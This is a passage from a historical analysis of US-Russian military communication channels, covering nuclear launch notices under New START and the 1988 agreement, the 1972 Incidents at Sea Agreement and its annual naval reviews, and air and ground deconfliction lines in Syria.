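The centres' staff can also send messages that no treaty requires. After the attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001, American forces went on alert while the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell the Russians that the United States had moved to DEFCON 3 and that this was "not directed at Russia". (The State Department's history calls DEFCON 3 the highest alert level, but it is the middle of five.) Moscow could not verify American intentions, but television coverage of the attacks made the reason for the alert clear.

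The centres have also handled notices about cyber incidents since 2013. American officials later told reporters that on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used this arrangement to complain of malicious activity against election systems from servers in Russia and to warn Moscow against interfering in the vote.

This message differed from a launch notice in almost every way that affects whether a message is believed. Russia already knew more about its own conduct than Washington did. It could learn from the message how much Washington had noticed and how seriously Washington took the matter, but Washington could learn little from a denial, because a guilty government and an innocent one would both deny the charge. Russia continued to deny interfering. A server's location does not prove who gave the orders, and Washington had no evidence,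 comparable to a radar track, that both governments would accept.

The accusation was delivered over the link, but years of accurate missile notices gave neither side a reason to believe the other about hacking. Routine notices continued despite the dispute. In 2017 the centres exchanged 2,207 notices under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces.

### New START: what stopped and what continued

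By 1 February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notices under New START, according to State Department figures quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Some announced launches, but most reported changes in the status or location of missiles, launchers and bombers. The director of the American centre gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov the yearly counts:

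| Year | From Russia | From the United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 | 2,207 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 | 2,420 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 | 2,368 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 | 2,120 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 | 1,704 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 | 2,073 |

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the number of notices that year was about a fifth higher than in 2021. The two sides had halted inspections, one of the main ways of checking the notices, in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never resumed inspections, but the notices continued. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that a large number of notices does not prove that the centres reduced the danger of war. It does show that staff on both sides kept to the procedure while their governments were barely speaking.

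On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. The same day the Russian foreign ministry promised to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, in a statement quoted in *Russia suspends participation* (2023). The treaty's notices were still arriving on 27 February, a State Department official said in ExchangeMonitor's *US still waiting for Russia to explain* (2023). Those notices stopped the next day, when Putin signed the suspension into law.

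After Russia stopped sending New START notices, the United States kept sending its own for three months, hoping to draw Russia back, and stopped on 1 June 2023. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), it continued to send notices of missile launches and the notices of major strategic exercises required by a 1989 agreement. Operators still tested the line several times a day.

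Both governments therefore withheld New START notices but kept sending launch notices over the same link. The State Department's explanation of what it was withholding suggests why. Most New START notices helped each side verify that the other was keeping to the treaty, so withholding them deprived the other side of something it wanted. Russia tied its return to the treaty to an end to American support for Ukraine, and Washington did not want Moscow to benefit from a treaty it was refusing to carry out. Launch notices are poorly suited to this kind of bargaining, because a government that withholds one risks having its own test mistaken for an attack.

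New START expired on 5 February 2026, but the 1988 agreement has no end date and did not depend on it. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides still comply, because neither has accused the other of failing to. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is not strong, since the notices are confidential and a government may have reasons not to complain. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated that November, adds that Russian officials have reaffirmed their commitment to launch notices.

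### The Oreshnik notice of 21 November 2024

Russia first used its new Oreshnik ballistic missile in war on 21 November 2024, firing it at an aerospace plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon's deputy spokesperson, Sabrina Singh, said the same day that Russia had notified the United States "briefly before the launch through nuclear risk reduction channels", according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*. The next day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the notice came 30 minutes before the launch, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. Neither statement included the wording of the notice.

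Whether Russia owed the United States a notice is disputed. Peskov said it did not, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile and the 1988 agreement covers intercontinental ones. He called the warning automatic, then two days later called it a responsible act, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks Moscow appears to be meeting its obligations under the agreement, according to Meduza's *Russia hits gas field near Lviv in suspected Oreshnik ballistic missile strike* (2026). The agreement could cover the Oreshnik, because the Pentagon says the missile derives from an intercontinental model, the RS-26, and the 1988 text does not define "intercontinental". But if it does, Russia's 30 minutes' notice fell far short of the required 24 hours.

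Moscow may have given some notice earlier. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of Oreshnik missile strike before attack on Dnipro* reported that the United States had already warned Ukraine and its allies that Russia might test such a missile, though the warning could equally have come from American intelligence. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) called it unclear whether Russia had given notice of a suspected second Oreshnik strike, near Lviv in January 2026. Before that strike, the American embassy in Kyiv warned of a possible large air attack "over the next several days", which would fit either a notice valid for four days or ordinary intelligence.

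The 2024 notice gave early-warning crews advance word of an Oreshnik launch that they might otherwise have mistaken for a long-range nuclear missile in the first few minutes. Janes reported that Singh told reporters the Oreshnik and an intercontinental missile have similar flight paths and high trajectories, which explained why early assessments of the weapon had differed. The United States did not change its nuclear posture.

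The notice probably made a false alarm less likely, but no public evidence shows that there would have been one without it. American officials already expected a launch, and their own tracking would soon have shown a single missile heading for Ukraine.

Russia had a selfish reason to be truthful. Putin presented the strike as a response to Ukraine's use of American and British long-range weapons, so he presumably wanted the missile to frighten Washington without making it think a nuclear war had begun. Moscow may have waited until the last half hour because Washington could have passed an earlier warning to Ukraine, giving it more time to prepare. The case also shows that a notice does not guarantee that a launch is only a test. The centres' procedures were meant to keep tests from being mistaken for attacks, but Russia used them to announce an attack on a third country.

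### Launch notices in 2026

The United States has been trying to extend launch notices to other nuclear powers, above all China. China has exchanged them with Russia under a 2009 agreement but has refused a formal arrangement with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of helping American intelligence. It did notify the United States before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. It reportedly gave little warning of a submarine-launched test on 6 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

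Five weeks later, 41 governments, including the United States, called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. In the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), they complained of recent missile tests in the Pacific without naming a country. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the American appeals as untenable and said Russia did not consider them addressed to it, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that Russia is abandoning the 1988 agreement, which already commits it to give Washington 24 hours' notice.

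On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. An American proposal for launch notices among all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had failed to win consensus by May.

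## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas, which set rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft. A launch notice covers a single event that the sender has planned, but ships and aircraft that follow each other for weeks can collide by accident. Heads of government are poorly suited to arguing about which ship should have turned first, and the agreement also gave the two navies a way to complain to each other. The navies kept using it when their governments were hardly speaking.

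### Dangerous encounters and two rounds of talks

David Winkler, a former US naval officer, is the leading historian of the agreement. McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, explains that the earliest trouble was in the air. In the 1950s more than a hundred airmen died as American aircraft flew near, and sometimes into, Soviet territory to find radars. Satellites later took over much of this work. But after the United States began putting nuclear missiles on submarines in 1960, the Soviet Union built up its navy, beginning with spy ships disguised as trawlers. These manoeuvred aggressively around American carriers and sometimes hit other ships, but the danger was limited because they were unarmed. In the second half of the 1960s American crews increasingly faced Soviet warships.

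Soviet and American crews forced each other's ships to swerve, flew low over their decks, aimed guns and torpedo tubes at them and shone searchlights at the bridge, where officers steer (Chai, 2003, *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*). In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan while it was trying to keep them away from a carrier. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes over the carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the sea as it turned for another. The bomber's whole crew died, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

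Some of this was accidental and some was deliberate. Chai, a Taiwanese naval officer, thinks that the crews mostly wanted intelligence about the other side's ships, but that governments also used harassment to send political messages. Rules can help when the aim is intelligence, since a ship can usually watch another from a safer distance. They are less likely to help when the aim is to send a political message, because such a message depends on frightening someone.

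The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. McKinney reports that Soviet officials apparently feared that one of their own young, inexperienced officers might rashly start a confrontation between the superpowers. If so, keeping to any rules they signed was in their own interest. The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that two nine-day sessions were enough because naval staffs held a practical discussion away from public political attention.

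In their main dispute, the Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to say how close a ship or aircraft could come, while the Americans wanted only general rules of conduct. According to Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet side gave way on the understanding that the two navies could return to the subject. They have never settled it. On 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the bomber crashed beside the *Essex*, John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow during President Nixon's summit with Brezhnev.

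### The rules

Ships near each other must stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision. They must not get in the way of the other navy's formations, or of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may watch the other side's vessels, but only from a safe distance and without "embarrassing or endangering" them, in the wording quoted by FAS. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*). They also may not launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges. Pilots must approach ships with caution, and may not perform aerobatics over them or drop anything dangerous near them.

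The agreement requires ships in sight of each other to signal their manoeuvres, using international signals or others agreed by the two navies. In April 2021, the US Navy reissued its table of extra signals for use with the Russians, in *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea* (2021). A false signal endangers the sender too, and the other captain will see that it was false within a minute or so.

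Each side must also give notice, generally three to five days ahead, of any planned action that could endanger ships or aircraft. Pedrozo explains that these warnings go out as notices to mariners and airmen, so they reach everyone in the area, whereas the launch notices between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are confidential.

The two sides exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its embassy in the other capital. Delegations from the two navies also meet once a year to review how the agreement is working. The first meeting produced a protocol, which the governments signed on 22 May 1973. According to FAS and Pedrozo, the two sides promised in it not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships. This is narrower than extending the whole agreement to merchant ships, which is how the protocol is sometimes described.

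The agreement doesn't limit how many ships either side may have or where they may go. Because the Americans won the argument about distances, it also sets no minimum distances, which makes some of its rules hard to check. A radar record can show that an aircraft came within 100 metres of a ship, but not whether its pilot used enough caution. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, then chair of the Russian parliament's defence committee, was still complaining about the missing distances. Moss, an American, suggested a year later that the Russians might have a point, since crews can now measure distances easily.

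### Officers, privacy and a lie about luggage

According to McKinney, Winkler considers both the yearly reviews and the rule that complaints go through naval attachés rather than diplomats essential to the agreement's long life. Chai's explanation is similar: naval officers drafted the rules, prepared thoroughly for the reviews, shared a professional vocabulary, attracted little publicity and could verify much of what they discussed.

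Two officers who have commanded ships can discuss whether a turn was dangerous without discussing whose foreign policy was to blame. Privacy makes it easier for one of them to concede fault. An admiral who publicly admits that his destroyer was at fault gives the other government a propaganda victory and will probably have to explain himself at home.

The agreement also gave the Soviet navy status, since it was the only Soviet service that dealt directly with its American counterpart. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement for this distinction, while his own side saw it as a technical matter. Soviet admirals would have been reluctant to lose that status over a minor dispute at sea.

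Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* describes the first annual review, which opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, had told its members not to boast, posture or try to learn any secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. His last instruction was "Be absolutely, completely honest with them!"

The Soviet delegation then changed planes in New York and arrived without its luggage. When Weinel came to the hotel the next morning, the Soviet leader, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, asked him where the luggage was. Weinel replied, for reasons he said he never understood, that the Americans hadn't finished searching it but should be done by about ten. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast. For the rest of the visit he told people that Weinel was an honest man and that he trusted him completely. When Weinel landed in Moscow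 a year later, the Russians timed the delivery of his luggage at a little over four minutes.

The answer was false, but Alekseyev had some reason to believe it. It sounded like an embarrassing truth, because a host trying to deceive a guest would not normally invent a search of the guest's bags. The story comes from Weinel's own memory, though, and Alekseyev may simply have enjoyed the joke. Even if the two men came to trust each other, their trust can explain only the first few meetings. The reviews continued long after both had left, under officers who had to judge each other mainly by what their ships did.

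### How a complaint works

The agreement has no court or penalties. One navy complains through the naval attaché, the other may investigate, and the delegations discuss the case at the next review. Each can bring its own evidence because each had a crew at the scene.

The US Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), an order to the fleet, requires ships and aircraft to report violations of the agreement within 15 days. Commanders must check every encounter that produces a visual report, normally photographs or video, for violations, and headquarters evaluates the doubtful cases before the yearly meeting. According to the order, crews report too few incidents, which weakens the American position in the talks.

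Film and logs help most with questions of fact, such as how close an aircraft came or whether a gun was pointing at a ship. They also discourage false claims, since the other delegation may have its own film. They are less useful when the two sides agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was dangerous.

In these cases the useful outcome is a change in behaviour, which doesn't require anyone to confess. John Lehman, the US secretary of the navy, said at a news conference in 1983 that when the Americans noticed a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets disliked the way American fighters came up alongside Soviet bombers approaching American exercises, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Each navy could see for itself whether the other had kept its word.

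### Afghanistan and the Korean airliner

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was the first serious test of whether the reviews would survive a political crisis. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* describes how the United States sent a landing ship, the *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea the following spring. The Americans counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed before the end of the month.

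The yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and Pentagon officials had already thought about moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponement because the Soviet Union might claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. The review was also where the United States could seek redress for violations, and it now had eight to complain about. Cifrino's view prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow.

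The Americans showed their disapproval of the invasion of Afghanistan by refusing the lavish entertainment outside the capital that usually accompanied the talks. Their Soviet hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The austerity continued under President Reagan. Soviet delegates had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. The talks themselves remained cordial. Cutting back the hospitality allowed the Americans to punish the Soviet Union without damaging the channel.

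On 1 September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, remembered the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviet ships then stopped the harassment.

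Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called the harassment a very severe challenge to the agreement, but found the Soviet delegation conciliatory and open about it at the 1984 review. Meanwhile, the two governments were accusing each other over the airliner. The Soviet navy could agree to change how its ships behaved without conceding anything about the shootdown, and the Americans could see at once whether the harassment had stopped. However, the evidence is one-sided, since both admirals were American, and McKinney's main criticism of Winkler's book is that it uses almost no Russian sources. It is therefore hard to know whether Soviet officers thought they had been in the wrong or only wanted to avoid losing the agreement over the quarrel.

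### The Black Sea collisions

The agreement applied only on the high seas, not in the territorial sea, which lies closer to the coast and belongs to the coastal state. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through the territorial sea if they do nothing threatening. In 1979 President Carter's administration began a more assertive programme of sending American ships into waters where it thought other countries claimed too much control. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about what innocent passage allowed, and the 1972 rules did not cover how their ships should behave in such a dispute.

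Early in 1988 the Reagan administration sent two warships through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to make a legal point, and Soviet vessels rammed both. Ramming them on the high seas would plainly have broken the agreement, but in these waters each government could say that the law was on its side. The rules were also meant to prevent accidents, and the Soviet crews hit the ships on purpose.

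The yearly review was more flexible than the rules. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral protested that such operations were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the head of the American delegation, agreed and later recommended that the United States back off. The governments settled the matter at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989. The Soviet Union accepted the right of innocent passage in a joint statement on the law, and the United States tacitly stopped demonstrating it off the Soviet coast. The admirals could agree privately that the voyages were unwise, but the two governments had to resolve the underlying dispute over law and territory.

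### After Crimea

The US and Russian navies held no review in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. They had last met in November 2013. They met again on 10 June 2015 at the US Sixth Fleet's headquarters in Naples, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015). By then the European Leadership Network, a research group, had counted almost 40 dangerous incidents between Russian and Western forces since the crisis began.

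In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft flew repeatedly past the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, once coming within an estimated 30 feet. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) dates the next review to 8 June that year in Moscow. The Russian defence ministry also placed it in Moscow, according to TASS. Copp, in *Stars and Stripes*, placed it in Naples, probably confusing it with the previous year's review. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said the Americans told the Russians at the meeting that such flying was "just not helpful". Copp reported that the US Navy no longer communicated regularly with Russia because of Crimea, but had kept this meeting.

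The complaint did not have the effect Lehman described in 1983. In February 2017 a Russian aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots, and that November a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. Russian commanders may have ordered these flights to show displeasure at NATO ships near Russia's coasts. If so, they already knew the flights were alarming, and hearing this from an American admiral gave them no reason to stop.

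The reviews nevertheless continued, in Newport in 2017, Moscow in 2018 and Washington in 2019. The navies skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). That appears to be the latest review either side has announced. The American order about underreported incidents went out on 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and still required commanders to prepare for the yearly talks.

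Neither government appears to have withdrawn from the agreement since then, so it was probably still in force in 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear whether the admirals still meet. On 5 February 2026 the two countries agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore high-level military contacts, which had been suspended since autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). Those contacts are separate from the naval reviews, so restoring them does not show that the reviews have resumed.

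Russia still wants agreements of this kind, or at least offers them. Twelve NATO members signed one with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Denmark did not. In October 2026, after a Russian corvette fired warning flares when a Danish helicopter came close, the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said that Denmark had ignored repeated offers of an agreement, Kommersant reported. The statement also served to blame Denmark for the danger. Norway, which does have an agreement, planned talks with Russia on incidents at sea by the end of the year, according to Vedomosti. A few days later, RT reported that the Russian embassy in Oslo had received no such proposal.

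### Did the agreement make the seas safer?

Incidents reportedly fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of signing. Pedrozo takes this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain who counted the incidents or what they counted as one.

Winkler's own lists, however, show a modest fall in hostile encounters after the agreement. They contain some 250 between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 since, according to Bogart, in *Book Review*. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year from 1972 to 2016. The later list also includes encounters with China, which has a separate maritime consultation agreement with the United States, so the fall in encounters with Soviet and Russian forces must have been larger.

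The two sets of figures must count different things, because three years at 100 incidents a year would produce more than Winkler lists for 27 years. McVadon's figure presumably includes many minor episodes that Winkler's list leaves out. Neither count adjusts for the number of ships at sea or how often they met. The agreement may also have led crews to report a larger share of incidents, which would hide part of any real improvement. After 1972, American crews had to report violations, and their reports were useful at a meeting.

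Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He had access to the navy's records, but he was also defending a policy he liked. Pedrozo points to the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Together, this evidence suggests that incidents probably did fall, though by how much is unknown.

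Other changes in the same years may also have reduced incidents. Relations were improving when Nixon went to Moscow, and less hostile governments might have restrained their captains without any agreement. Winkler traces the earlier incidents partly to the war in Vietnam, which brought the two navies close together, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Soviet officers also gained experience. New international collision regulations came into force only in 1977, too late to explain a fall in incidents by 1974, although in 2011 the head of the US Navy argued that they were all the American and Chinese navies needed.

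Better relations cannot be the whole explanation either, because Lehman's favourable reports date from 1983 and 1985, when relations were very bad. The best evidence that the agreement helped is that, on several occasions, one navy complained about a particular practice and the other stopped it. The Black Sea collisions also suggest that it helped, since they happened where the rules did not apply. However, both sides had sought that confrontation and might have done so whatever the rules were.

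Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, used American records of the negotiations to argue that both governments cared less about their common safety than about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In his view, the agreement changed the form of their confrontation but did not ease the tension between them. His talk is summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*.

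The quarrel over distances supports him on the first point, since each side held out for the kind of rule it preferred. The flights past the *Donald Cook* and the *Porter* also support him, because they suggest that governments wanting to intimidate will still do so. *Countering Russia at Sea*, an article on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, argues that encounters were getting worse even after the navies had reaffirmed the agreement, and cites a near-collision between an American cruiser and a Russian destroyer in the Pacific. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) calls it unclear how well existing arrangements would cope with incidents at sea.

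The agreement's drafters had not set out to end the rivalry, but changing how two sides confront each other can save lives. In 1983, Soviet bombers still approached American naval exercises, and American fighters still went up to meet them. The fighters had changed only how they came alongside, because Soviet officers had complained that the old way was dangerous.

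## Two deconfliction channels in Syria, one military and one humanitarian

The 1972 agreement applied only at sea, so American and Russian pilots had no such rules over Syria when Russia began bombing there in September 2015. Russia wanted to save President Bashar al-Assad from defeat in a civil war. An American-led coalition had already been bombing Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of eastern Syria, for a year. Within about three weeks of Russia's first strikes, the two militaries agreed on a telephone line to keep their aircraft apart.

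The United Nations kept a list of hospitals and aid sites in Syria and sent their coordinates to armed forces, including Russia's, a practice it also called deconfliction. Russia stopped taking part in June 2020, after an inquiry had found it highly probable that Syrian forces or their allies had bombed sites on the list. The military line was still open when Assad fell in December 2024.

### The memorandum of October 2015

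According to Weiss and Ng, a three-star Russian general walked into the US defence attaché's office in Baghdad at the end of September and demanded that American aircraft stop flying over Syria. The American flights continued, and over the next few weeks Russian pilots came close to American drones and warplanes. On 20 October the US and Russian defence ministries signed a memorandum on air safety, which took effect immediately.

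Besides the radio frequencies and the telephone line, the memorandum required crews to maintain professional airmanship at all times and set up a working group to deal with problems. According to *US, Russia sign memorandum on air safety in Syria* (Ferdinando, 2015), the Pentagon said the memorandum did not include zones of cooperation, intelligence sharing or any information about targets. Russia's deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, said the memorandum covered drones as well as manned aircraft, Interfax reported in *Communication, mutual aid channels to be established* (2015).

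Aircraft also had to keep a "safe distance" from each other. DW's *US and Russia sign 'memo' on Syrian airspace* (2015) reported that the Americans agreed to a Russian request to keep the text secret, so the public does not know whether it specifies a distance. Secrecy let each government describe the deal as it liked. Antonov said it showed great potential for cooperation against terrorism. The Pentagon's press secretary, Peter Cook, said the need for a memorandum showed how worried Washington was about Russia's activities.

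That month Putin complained that the Americans had refused Russia's requests for a list of terrorist targets and a list of places it should not bomb. The refusal kept the channel narrow. The second list would also have revealed to Moscow the locations of America's Syrian allies, some of whom Russian aircraft were already bombing. The UN list later ran into the same difficulty.

Andrei Frolov, editor of the journal *Moscow Defense Brief*, dismissed the memorandum as a token gesture in an April 2017 Moscow Times article, *What Is the Syria Air Safety Agreement Russia Just Tore Up*. He argued that both air forces already knew how to fly safely near foreign aircraft. He may be right about the flying rules, which require little more than good airmanship, but his argument is less convincing about the telephone line, which officers used every day.

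### The telephone at Al Udeid

The American end of the line was at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. A colonel on each side was responsible for the line, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Russia condemns U.S. missile strike on Syria, suspends key air agreement* (2017). A Washington Times reporter who visited the base in October 2017 found an ordinary black plastic telephone that looked like a 1990s model. Two linguists, both native Russian speakers, handled the conversations.

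Officers made 10 to 12 calls a day in August 2017, according to VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*. By October, Major General David Nahom, a senior commander of the American air campaign, put the figure at 15 to 20. Islamic State was losing territory, and both air forces were crowding into the airspace over the land it still held. Some calls were scheduled. In others, Nahom said, the Russians announced that they were about to strike a certain place and asked whether the Americans had any "friendlies on the ground there".

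Each side could check what the other told it, which made the other easier to believe. Both countries had radar that covered most of Syria, and few other air forces flew there, so an officer who gave a false position could expect the other side to notice within minutes. At ten calls a day, each side had more than 3,500 chances a year to compare the other's statements with its own radar data.

The line clearly changed what the Americans did in September 2016, when their aircraft attacked Syrian government soldiers near the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters and killing dozens. The Russians telephoned to say that the targets were Syrian soldiers, and the Americans stopped at once. They could not have verified the claim in the time available, but Russia had little reason to protect Islamic State, and a pause would do the Americans little harm if the claim turned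 out to be false. Syria still declared an end to the ceasefire then in force within days.

Three months earlier, the Russians had not stopped when the Americans made a similar call. In June 2016 Russian aircraft dropped cluster munitions on al-Tanf, a remote garrison near the Jordanian and Iraqi borders where the coalition trained Syrian fighters. American officers telephoned the Russians to ask them to stop. Ninety minutes later Russian aircraft struck again, and their pilots ignored messages from an American surveillance plane on the agreed emergency frequencies.

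### Two suspensions in 2017

The Americans used the line to warn the Russians before US missiles hit the Syrian air base in April 2017. Russia announced on 7 April that it was suspending the memorandum, but its foreign ministry spokeswoman said the same day that Moscow would consider reactivating it. According to The Washington Times, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said five days later that Putin was willing to restore it if Washington reaffirmed that it was fighting Islamic State and not trying to bring down Assad.

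Lavrov wanted something in return for restoring an arrangement that Russia had not entirely withdrawn. On 10 April a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the two sides were still deconflicting "as necessary", but would not say how. On 6 May General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's general staff, agreed by telephone to resume the memorandum in full, according to Gulf News' *Russia says agrees with US to implement Syria air agreement*. Frolov thought Russia had suspended it to save face. That explanation fits the record better than the idea that Russia really meant to close the line, since Russian crews needed it as much as American ones did.

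CENTCOM's *Coalition Defends Partner Forces from Syrian Fighter Jet Attack* (2017) gives the coalition's timetable for the day an American pilot shot down a Syrian jet, 18 June 2017. At about 4.30 p.m. forces loyal to Assad attacked a town held by the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), an alliance of Kurdish and Arab fighters whom the United States supported against Islamic State. Coalition aircraft flew low to scare the attackers off, and officers telephoned the Russians to ask for the firing to stop. At 6.43 p.m. a Syrian Su-22 dropped bombs near the SDF, and an American fighter immediately shot it down. Unnamed US officials later told Reuters that two Russian fighters had watched from above and that an American stealth fighter had been flying higher than them.

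Russia's defence ministry announced another suspension, complaining that the Americans had not used the line before shooting the jet down. The Americans had said they called about the fighting on the ground. Both accounts may be true, because a pilot who fires immediately leaves no time for a second call about the jet.

The ministry also said that its air defences would track coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates River in eastern Syria and treat them as targets. In response, the Americans moved some of their aircraft and Australia paused its strikes in Syria, according to RFE/RL's *Pentagon Seeks To Cool Tensions With Russia After Clash Over Jet Downing*. But the telephone line kept working. Dunford said the next morning that the link was "still ongoing", The Washington Times reported, although in the same speech he promised to work to re-establish deconfliction. Four days later a coalition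 spokesman said the line "remains open", according to Task & Purpose's *US Coalition Hints It Might Still Be In Contact With Russian Forces*.

All these assurances came from Americans, who had an interest in sounding calm. But if the line had been dead for weeks in the spring or summer of 2017, the two air forces would have been very lucky to avoid each other, and it is hard to see how calls could have reached ten a day by August.

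### "Are we going to talk or are we going to fight?"

The line at Al Udeid was for aircraft. *The Weirdest War* (2022), published by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, is the best account of how the American and Russian armies dealt with each other on the ground. Robert Hamilton, who wrote it, is a US Army colonel who ran the American side of that contact in 2017. It is one officer's memory, and Russian officers would presumably tell some of it differently.

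Hamilton got the job because of a Russian threat. A few weeks before he deployed, Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the Russian commander in Syria, telephoned Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition commander, and said Russian forces would attack the Americans at al-Tanf unless they left within 48 hours. Townsend asked, "Are we going to talk or are we going to fight?" If they were going to fight, he said, he would hang up and tell his commander at al-Tanf to prepare. Zarudnitsky said he would prefer to talk, and the Russians did not attack.

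The call had come without warning through the air cell in Qatar, and a young airman on night duty had to interpret it. Townsend decided he needed his own cell for ground operations. He wanted the interpreter in the room with him so they could exchange looks or mute the telephone and confer. Hamilton directed the new cell, which had four interpreters, and advised Townsend on Russia.

Ground deconfliction was also a different task from air deconfliction. Aircraft move faster, but nobody had a complete picture of who was where on the ground. There were far more armed groups than air forces, and the groups' loyalties could change with little warning. An officer who heard that a village was full of Islamic State fighters could not check the report on radar.

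The Russians made use of this. After the SDF began advancing down the east bank of the Euphrates in September 2017, the Russian headquarters would call or write to say that it believed Islamic State was in some area and proposed to strike there. Hamilton's cell would answer that the SDF and American troops were there and ask the Russians to cancel. The Russians usually struck anyway, dropping shells or missiles just in front of the advancing fighters and sometimes wounding them. The Americans called these "dirt strikes". Hamilton is sure the aim was to stop the SDF's advance.

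The warnings therefore gave the correct location of the shelling but, if Hamilton is right, a false reason for it. The Americans could rely on the location even if they didn't believe the reason. A Russian officer who wanted to frighten the SDF without killing an American had good reason to say accurately where the shells would fall, and he needed an excuse for firing them.

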